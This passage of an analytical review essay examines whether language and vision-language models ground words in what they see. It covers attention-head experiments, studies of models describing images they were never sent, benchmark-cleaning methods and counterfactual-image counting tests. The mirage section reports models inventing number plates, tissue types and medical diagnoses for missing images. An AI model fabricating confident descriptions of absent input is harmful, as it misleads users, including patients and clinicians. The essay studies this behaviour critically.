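Wu and colleagues trained small models from scratch, including 12-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The models received "book" in a note and "book" in speech as unrelated numbers, so they had to learn any connection between them.

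In one test, a note stated that the child had asked for a new book, and the child then said "I love this". The model had to predict the next spoken word. In the comparison condition, the note mentioned a toy instead, but the target was still the spoken word "book". The test used ten such contexts for each of 100 nouns, and each of the other 99 nouns was used in turn as the mismatch.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The grounding information gain is the average surprisal with a mismatched note minus the average surprisal with the matching note. Suppose "book" has a probability of 0.05 after the note about a book and 0.005 after the note about a toy. The surprisals are 3.0 and 5.3, so the gain is 2.3. A gain of zero would mean that the matching note didn't help predict the word.

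Wu and colleagues checked whether the gain merely reflected how often the two tokens for a word had occurred together. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in gain among the nouns these counts explained. The explained share rose early in training and then fell, while the gain grew steadily throughout. They conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the link.

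That conclusion seems too strong. A student learning French from flashcards, some of which come up more often than others, will know the frequent cards best after a week. After a year, the student will know nearly all the cards, so frequency will no longer predict which ones they know, even though they learned every word from the cards. Similarly, the falling share shows that the differences between nouns stopped depending on these counts, but the model could still have learned the links from co-occurrence alone. Scrambling the pairings, as Vong and colleagues did, would be a better test.

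### The heads that carry the link

The evidence from inside the network is stronger. A transformer's attention heads let its computation at one position use the vectors at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each of these connections between positions affected the prediction. The connections from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word affected it most in layers 7 to 9 of 12. Predictions read from the model's vectors also began to improve markedly around layer 7.

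The researchers identified two kinds of attention head. Gather heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, collect information from earlier words at the position of the noun in the note. Aggregate heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carry information from that noun to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. In one example, a note about painting a picture of a horse came before "my favorite animal is the". Only one head in the network met the definition of an aggregate head, and it carried information from "horse" in the note to the prediction.

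Wu and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by setting their outputs to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the average surprisal of the correct word after 20,000 training steps. With every head working, the average at that point was 4.77.

| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |
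| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Switching off the aggregate heads, about seven on average, typically cut the probability of the correct word by more than half. Some effect was expected, because the researchers chose heads whose connections seemed to influence the prediction. But they chose the gather heads in a similar way, and switching those off did no harm.

Mamba-2, a newer type of network that processes text in sequence, also learned the link. An LSTM, an older type, did not, even though its results increasingly reflected how often the two tokens occurred together. Wu and colleagues think it failed because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary and can't look up a particular earlier word, but they tested LSTMs of only one depth.

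### With photographs in place of notes

The version with notes won't persuade a sceptic, because a person wrote the notes. The "book" token in a note is just another symbol, and connecting it to the spoken "book" is like learning that "livre" in French texts goes with "book" in English ones. Harnad's dictionary learner could do that. Wu and colleagues accept that these experiments can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols to each other.

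They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A vision network trained only on images processed the photographs for the language model. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object. The correct word was again more likely when the object was present, but the difference was smaller. After 300,000 training steps, the correct word's average surprisal was 7.69. Switching off about 34 attention heads that drew mainly on the part of the image containing the object raised it to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

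A surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200, so the model was still poor at naming objects, even though the photograph made the correct name more likely. Wu and colleagues found heads that behave similarly in LLaVA, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not test them by switching them off.

Here grounding means that information about a visible object travels along an identifiable route in the network and makes the model more likely to produce the object's name. Wu and colleagues contrast this with studies that report only correlations between images and text. Their interventions show that the route affects the model's output. The photograph causally links the route to the object, since a book reflects light into the camera and the vision network turns the resulting image into vectors.

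The models learned only a correlation between two inputs, but a child who learns "ball" by hearing it near balls also uses a correlation between inputs, so this can't be what separates the models from people. The sand example is a better reason for scepticism. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which can help them work out which of several visible things the speaker means. These models have only the frame and the words, so they can't easily distinguish what someone is talking about from whatever else is in the frame.

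The prompts in the photograph experiment were questions such as "what is it?", which give no clue to the answer, so the model had to use the image to do better than a general guess. A model can easily answer other questions, such as how many legs a dog has, without the image.

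## Visual questions answered with the image removed

A simple way to test whether a question needs its picture is to remove the picture and ask again. By 2017, researchers knew that models could answer many questions in early picture tests from the wording alone, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study of this kind that drew press attention, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models of late 2025 would describe pictures they had not been sent, and often choose the right answer as well.

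### Describing a picture that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues put together 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories. They sent the questions, without pictures or further instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages over 60% of the time.

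The models often gave very specific details. When asked for a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and said it was from Texas. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and skin cancers. If an upload failed in a hospital, such an answer could send someone for urgent treatment they don't need.

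The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when they were instructed to base their statements on the visual evidence, but the models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 vision-language models, using a collection that included blank and unrelated images.

A model that describes a missing picture may still use the pictures it gets. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour to training. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so a model never learns to point one out. Training also only weakly discourages a model from ignoring a picture when the question makes the answer predictable. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a higher average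 penalty than the best one that uses them, by exactly the amount of information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose 98 of every 100 dogs in the training photographs have four legs and the other two have three. A model that always gives those odds has an average penalty of 0.10, so learning to count the legs perfectly would reduce the penalty by only 0.10, to zero. If the question is which of four equally common colours a car is, learning to identify the colour from the image reduces the average penalty by 1.39.

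Ahmed and colleagues then fine-tuned ten vision-language models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank one or a wrong one, training them to refuse when the picture was blank or wrong. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate on blank images fell from 74% to 0.4%. Accuracy with the right picture was 47% before and 46–53% after, but the share of valid questions the model refused rose from 3% to about 15%. Mirages therefore seem to be largely a habit of answering that further training can change.

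The same model's behaviour before this training is more relevant to grounding. It produced mirages for 74% of blank images but only 24% of pictures from an unrelated domain, where a response that described the actual picture didn't count as a mirage. So the unrelated pictures affected its answers.

### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without the images and 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 67%. Across six tests, each of four models had an average mirage score between 70% and 80%. Average scores for the individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests towards the top.

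When a question's wording and its image both give the answer, removing the image doesn't show which one the model used when it had both. A geography student can say which river runs through Paris without looking at the map in the exam paper, but she may still be able to read the map, and may have checked it before answering. So these results don't support the claim in The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of the models' performance.

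Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on at least two tests. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without the images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

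Guessing raises the mirage score too. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. If it answered every question correctly with the scans, its mirage score would still be about 50%. In a 300-question yes/no test reported in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA scored 94% with images. Without them it answered "no" every time and scored 50%, for a mirage score of 53%.

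*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. This would reduce LLaVA's 53% to zero. For one small model, two tests had nearly equal raw ratios of 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The same correction, applied to Asadi and colleagues' published figures for MedXpertQA-MM, lowers GPT-5.1's score from 67% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 31%. The corrected scores are still substantial, so the models were getting real help from the text.

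### Guessing and practising

The instructions for five of the six tests said that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that noticed the image was missing had to choose anyway, so its answer doesn't show that it assumed there was an image. Asadi and colleagues therefore compared these instructions with a version that told GPT-5.1 there was no image and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess and better in five.

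They conclude that models work differently when they behave as though an image were present, using hidden patterns in the questions that they don't use when openly guessing. The drop is a good reason not to rely on asking a model to guess when checking whether a test needs its images. But they tried this with only one model, and asking for a guess may make it reason less carefully. Comparing the length and content of its reasoning in the two conditions would help separate these explanations.

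Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, responds that "something is deeply wrong". That is certainly true of the test, since a model can do very well on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. The text-only model had learned from 100,000 questions which answers tend to go with which wordings, whereas the radiologists presumably had no such practice. The text-only model's success is not evidence that the other models, which received the X-rays, failed to use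 them.

### Deleting the questions that models get right

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for making existing tests fairer:

1. Give every model under comparison the whole test without its images.
2. Delete every question that at least one of them answers correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training questions, then delete whatever it can answer as well.
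4. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with the images restored.

They applied it to three tests with three models, leaving out the optional step. It deleted 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy with images before and after the deletions.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
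| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

The ranking changed on two of the three tests, and Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers based on text had inflated the original scores. But only the second- and third-place models swapped places, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests.

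The deletions overstate the share of questions that can be answered without an image, because random guessing would also delete many questions. Asadi and colleagues don't compare the deletions with chance. Three independent guessers all miss a four-option question with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, so at least one of them gets it right 58% of the time. With five options, the figure is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. MMMU-Pro has four options in their version, MedXpertQA-MM has five and MicroVQA has up to five. Three random guessers would therefore delete about three-quarters as many questions from MMMU-Pro as the real models did, and about two-thirds as many from the other two. Using more models increases this effect, and ten random guessers would delete 94% of a four-option test.

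Each model on its own got between 32% and 50% right without images, compared with 20–25% for guessing, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But there is little sign that the text gives away a fixed set of questions, because the three models should then mostly have succeeded on the same ones. The published counts imply that if the models' successes on MicroVQA had been unrelated, 79% of its questions would have been deleted, barely more than the actual 77%. Successes overlapped more on the other two tests, where 82% and 85% would have been deleted, compared with the actual 74% and 75%.

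Ahmed and colleagues applied the same deletion rule to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4,751 questions from ten tests. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions and 86% of the yes/no questions, while five random guessers would flag 70% and 97%. The shortfall is partly due to GPT-5.5, which returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. These counts provide almost no evidence about whether the questions need their images. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, which is more meaningful because a random guess would rarely be right.

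### Why the remaining questions are harder

Deleting questions that models guessed correctly also changes the mix of questions left. For example, a hypothetical test might have 2,000 four-option questions. The wording hints at the right answer in half of them and at a wrong answer in the other half. Three models take the test without images, each with the same independent chance of being right.

| Wording hints at | Questions | Each model right without image | Left after cleaning | Model right with image |
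|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1,000 | 70% | 27 | 90% |
| A wrong answer | 1,000 | 10% | 729 | 50% |

Questions with misleading wording make up half of the original test but 96% of the cleaned one. Accuracy with images falls from 70% to 51%, although the models and their use of pictures haven't changed. A drop like this therefore can't measure how much of the original score came from text.

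The real results show signs of this bias. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA when given the images. A model that got nothing from the images should score about 20% by guessing among the five options. Misleading wording is a likely reason GPT-5.1 scored lower.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) found the same bias in a test without images. Ovcharov took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders. He then removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, still without the question text, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%. The filtering therefore left questions whose options misled Haiku, but it did not stop a stronger model from answering from the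 options alone.

MMMU-Pro's makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but the three models in the Stanford study still answered 45–50% of the remaining questions correctly without images. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

The cleaned MMMU-Pro also provides some of the study's best evidence that the models use pictures. All three models had failed every one of its 428 questions without the images, but they scored between 67% and 73% with them. Guessing again would give about 25%. If the remaining questions tend to have misleading wording, the evidence is even stronger, because the models often had to go against what the text suggested.

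### Two possible kinds of mirage

A model that can answer without a picture might also be ignoring some of the pictures it receives. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its picture. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response with the picture mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing, they labelled its response with the picture not mirage-like.

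To stop a probe from relying on the topic, the researchers rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs with the same picture and almost the same question but opposite labels. On VQA-RAD, linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label with 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%, respectively. The probes' accuracy was 57–68% on the other two tests.

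Probes that used the difference between a model's vectors with and without the picture scored up to 97%, but this result is close to circular because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and the vectors were computed while the model processed those same responses.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the weaker results on the other tests come from mixing two kinds of mirage, which they call textual bias and the spurious image. In the first, the model works out the answer from the wording and ignores the picture. In the second, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting test questions to remove clues would deal with the first kind but not the second.

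To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how much a question's wording helps a model answer it. They took the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer after reading the question, and subtracted the logarithm of the probability it gives after only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the difference averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically multiplied the correct answer's probability by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD, the difference averaged −0.41, so the question typically reduced that probability by about a third. The wording therefore can't easily explain mirages on VQA-RAD, where the researchers expect spurious images.

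This is indirect evidence, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. One of their results counts against it. They trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the picture and questions that didn't, which should have improved accuracy if the original set mixed two kinds, but accuracy did not improve. They reply that people and models may need the picture for different questions. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder, so any false picture would have to form later, in the language part of the model.

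A deeper problem is that the labels don't distinguish a model that ignores a picture from one that uses it and gives the same answer it would have given without it. Suppose a model uses a normal chest X-ray to report that the lungs are clear. If it would have written the same report with no X-ray, the response counts as mirage-like even though the model used the picture. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to alter the vectors that represent the picture and see whether the answer changed, as Li and colleagues did with the vectors that represent the board in Othello-GPT.

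### Which tests need their pictures

Ahmed and colleagues' results for the same five models vary considerably from test to test. The table gives average accuracy on questions for which a model returned an answer in both conditions.

| Test | Subject | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA | Writing in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| VQA-RAD | Medical scans | 31% | 67% |
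| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical cases | 41% | 43% |

The models must have got most of their correct answers in the first two rows from the pictures, so they can make substantial use of images, though the last two rows alone might suggest otherwise. However, DocVQA and TextVQA mostly test whether a model can read words in an image, which is only a small part of connecting words to things.

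The strongest models of autumn 2026 also depend on the image when a test is hard to guess. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about what people infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and models answer in their own words. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 12%. The 6.6% is about 34 questions, but the model got only four right on all three attempts, so most of its correct answers without the pictures and videos were probably lucky guesses. Deleting every question it got right on a single attempt without them would therefore mostly remove questions it couldn't reliably answer that way.

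Models can differ widely in how well they use images even when the average drop in accuracy is smaller. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, and average accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% without the images. The spread between models was 38.6 percentage points with the images and 18.5 without them. Some of the extra spread presumably arose because some models got more from the images than others, but for ten of the models the wording or format of the questions also differed between conditions.

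Another control keeps the pictures but removes the written answer options. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify what happens before or after an action in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points when the options were sequences of frames instead of text. The model may have relied on clues in the written options, but the visual version may also be harder, because its wrong options included the correct frames in reverse order.

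Removing the images from a visual question test shows whether the test needs them. If a model's score hardly falls, the wording of the questions was enough to answer them, so the test can't show whether the model can use a picture. To test that ability, an experimenter has to keep the pictures and choose ones for which the answer suggested by the wording is wrong.

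## Pictures that contradict what is usually true

A counterfactual image is a picture altered to contradict what is usually true, such as one of a rabbit with four ears. A model's answer to a question about such a picture shows whether the model relied on the picture or on what is usually true.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on such pictures. These included birds with three legs, dogs with five, an Adidas logo with an extra stripe, and similarly altered flags, chess positions and game boards. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% when counting in the altered ones. For animals with an extra leg, they scored 2%. About 76% of their answers matched what is usually true. One of the seven tasks used optical illusions,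 on which the models scored 51%, no better than guessing. Without that task, the average would be about 11%.

Perfect scores on the ordinary pictures don't show that the models could count, though. A model that recognises a Go board can answer that it has 19 lines each way without counting them. If someone removes a line and the model still answers 19, it may not have used the picture, or it may have been unable to distinguish 18 lines from 19 and given the more likely number. Telling these explanations apart requires pictures with so few items that counting them should be easy.

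### Counting ears, wheels and legs

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures in *CounterCount*, mostly with small counts. An image generator made an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one feature, keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint the same. For example, a giraffe gained four heads, and a car gained two wheels. The researchers checked every pair by hand. They asked 16 models how many of that feature the subject had. The models chose from four numbers, which always included the usual number and the number in the altered picture.

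| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, which poor counting alone can't explain, since choosing at random among the three wrong options would make it 33% of errors.

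The human scores somewhat overstate how well individuals do. Each is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues also screened the participants with ten trial pictures, six of which were altered, including a three-legged cat, so the participants had good reason to expect unusual numbers. The models had no such preparation. Participants had to score about 88% to pass the screening, so individuals were probably still far better than the models, but the true gap may be smaller than 48 points.

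The choice of models and settings matters too. Fourteen of the 16 models were open and ran on a single graphics card. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not their companies' flagships, and both did worse on altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. The researchers switched reasoning off in the main test, so the models had to answer at once.

The models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a feature was missing, as on a dog with three legs, compared with 22–36% when there were extra features. A missing leg is a less clear-cut contradiction than an extra one, because in most photographs of a dog with three visible legs, the fourth is hidden behind another leg, and the question was how many legs the animal has, not how many are visible. People still answered correctly, though they may have learned how to read the question from the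 three-legged cat in the screening.

Difficulty with counting also contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more.

### What sets off the usual answer

A text-only model could answer "How many legs does this parrot have?" from the word "parrot", and a vision-language model might do the same. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names with general terms, so that the question became "How many legs does this animal have?" Accuracy and the share of answers giving the usual count hardly changed.

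Nothing in the new question distinguishes a parrot from a dog. If the models still answered "two" for the parrot, they must have recognised it as a parrot, or at least a bird, from the picture. Recognising the subject therefore triggers the prior. The test can't show whether the knowledge itself comes from vision or language. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that it comes from the vision side, but the vision encoder could recognise the parrot while the language part supplies the fact that parrots have two legs.

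Accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the altered picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes.

If recognition triggers the prior, making the subject harder to recognise should help. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the features to be counted. They also tried three other changes:

- They warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "Count only what you actually see."
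- They turned reasoning on for four of the models.
- They altered the 14 open models' attention heads so that the heads gave more weight to the part of the picture containing the features.

| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures, points | Usual counts, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the rest of the picture | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
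| Redirected attention | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

All four changes helped, but none closed much of the 42-point gap. The blurring result is a weak test of recognition, since a sharp, scaly leg still looks like a bird's leg. The attention result is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model on the test pictures and kept the best. Gemma-4-31B's gain of 0.9 points is five pictures. The researchers interpret the attention result as a sign that the models had the evidence but underused it. That seems right for the answers that changed, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

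Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as a model's reasoning got longer, then declined. But models may reason for longer about the pictures they find hardest, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the decline.

### Results for stronger models

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger closed models on 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes. One picture clearly shows that a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, when the correct answer is 114. When asked what he wrote, most models answered 114.

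Prior expectations differ between models, so Ma and colleagues first asked each model every question without the picture and treated its answer as its prior. They dropped the questions it got right. When they restored the picture for the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 answered 70% correctly and repeated its earlier answer on 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well. The other 4% of GPT-5.5's answers were different mistakes, so about 87% of its errors followed its prior. The errors are fewer than in the older tests, but most are still of the same kind.

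In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models were mostly better at resisting their priors, although the paper claims they are not. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of repeated answers fell from 52% to 30% in the InternVL3.5 family and from 63% to 37% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. Telling one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51% to 43%.

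GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, did worse in a harder test. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, used pairs of ordinary and altered pictures from five areas, including object parts, fashion logos and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and in nearly all its errors it gave the answer that is usually true. However, the prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is usual before asking about the picture, so the result is better evidence of how easily a reminder can mislead GPT-5 than of how it behaves without one.

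Sun and colleagues also gave the models a cropped or enlarged view of the altered part. The better of the two views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5. Of the six open models, one gained half a point and the other five did worse. For counting, even the better view lowered accuracy on average. A closer view should help a model that can't make out the detail, but it also tends to cut away the rest of the animal. That could remove the cue for what the model expects to see, or make the parts harder to count.

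At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Pro got all four altered drawings right in Batra's informal test (*Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025), though the six-legged cat had "Count carefully!" written beneath it.

Results on ordinary pictures suggest how well the newest models can see. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading systems on 55 sets of visual tasks, using the strongest suitable reasoning settings. The table gives some of Astra's scores.

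| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra matches people at judging how things are arranged in a flat picture but is still worse than they are at counting. In pathology, Rasheed and colleagues found that models could often locate the cell nuclei on a slide but struggled to identify their types. So a model can apply some words very well and others poorly, even within one picture.

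Newer models may have narrowed the gap in counting. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026 by a company that sells computer vision software, scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon at 92.3%. Its pictures show ordinary things, such as capsules in a blister pack, and some have more than 20 items to count. A model that can do this should be able to count a dog's legs. But neither Roboflow nor Rasheed and colleagues set out to test pictures that contradict what a model expects, so their scores don't show how often these models would say "four" when the dog has five legs.

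### Blue strawberries

Models sometimes follow the picture instead of their priors, even when asked what is usually true. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five small models pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models correctly named the colour in the picture at least 86% of the time, but when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often answered "blue". Their accuracy on questions about the usual colour was above 90% with an ordinary picture, but between 18% and 56% with a recoloured one.

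Here models followed the picture even when asked what is usually true. One likely reason the results differed from those for counting is that colour is easier to read. A strawberry's colour appears in nearly every square of the image that the strawberry covers, but to count legs, a model has to find each leg, keep it separate from the others and add up the total.

Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that carry the prior. Using the same picture, they changed the question from the colour shown to the usual colour, and copied the output of individual attention heads from one run into the other. Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads markedly affected the answer. Disabling the group of heads that promoted the switch between the two kinds of answer changed the answer to the "usually" question in 68–96% of cases, typically from red to blue, but changed the answer about the colour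 in the picture in only 0.8–7.5%. These models seem to report the visible colour by default, while reporting the usual colour depends on a few heads.

Lietzow and colleagues used only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. They found the heads by comparing two questions, so the heads may respond mainly to the word "usually" rather than settle conflicts between sight and knowledge in general. When the researchers compared two pictures instead, switching off the heads found that way changed up to 41% of the answers about the visible colour, so the default is less secure than the main result suggests. The models tested had 3 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

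A useful test would be to switch off the same heads while a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog. If the model stopped answering "four", the same mechanism would probably be behind both results. If it still answered "four", the counting errors would need another explanation.

### Showing the model a few examples

Besides warning a model that some pictures are odd, researchers can show it examples of how to answer questions about them. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt before each question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". Where possible, half of the examples used altered pictures. The questions covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects.

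With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues argue that if the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores should have risen equally on both kinds of picture.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the models already did so well on ordinary pictures that they had little room to improve. The losses in counting are better evidence. Both models gained about 30 points when counting in altered pictures but lost 6 or 7 in ordinary ones. A model that relies less on its prior should get worse at ordinary pictures, because the prior gives the right answer there.

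Examples did not make the models better at counting in general. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. With 8 to 16 plain shapes, where prior knowledge gives no clue to the answer, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others. So examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more direct test of recognition than blurring. They identified the image vectors that seemed to represent the subject, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it answered. Without any examples, Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other image vectors, chosen at random, helped less. This supports the view that the model answers "two" because it recognises the peacock, and that it can count legs better when it has less information about what the bird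 is.

Another argument that models see more than they report relies on *repeated sampling*, or asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its answers. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that models were 15 to 22 points more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries than in a single try, and argues that they had seen the evidence but suppressed it. But extra tries also help a model that is guessing. With two options, eight random guesses would include the right one 99.6% of the time. The result would be stronger evidence if the right answer came up more often than the wrong ones.

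### Missing grounding or badly weighted evidence

A model is sometimes right to follow a prior over what its vision registers. Suppose 2 in every 100 dogs in photographs have three legs, and a model's vision registers three legs for 90% of them. It also registers three legs for 5% of four-legged dogs, because one leg is hidden. Among 100 dogs, it will register three legs correctly for 1.8 and wrongly for 4.9 on average, so "four" is the better answer even when the model's vision registers three. If half of the dogs had three legs, as they might in a test, the figures would be 45 and 2.5, and "three" would be much better. Warnings and examples should therefore help a model that weighs the evidence sensibly, because they indicate that unusual pictures are common.

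This defence works less well for a picture of a giraffe with five heads. Hardly anyone has seen such a giraffe, so people's prior against it must be at least as strong as a model's, yet people have no trouble counting five heads. Their vision is reliable enough to outweigh the prior. A model that outputs "one" either has less reliable vision or gives its vision too little weight.

The experiments suggest that the errors have two causes. Examples and blocked vectors recovered many correct answers without adding any information about the picture in question, so the models must have had some evidence that they were not using. But accuracy also falls as the number of legs rises, and examples don't fix that, which points to a weakness in seeing or counting. The balance between the two causes probably varies with the model and the task.

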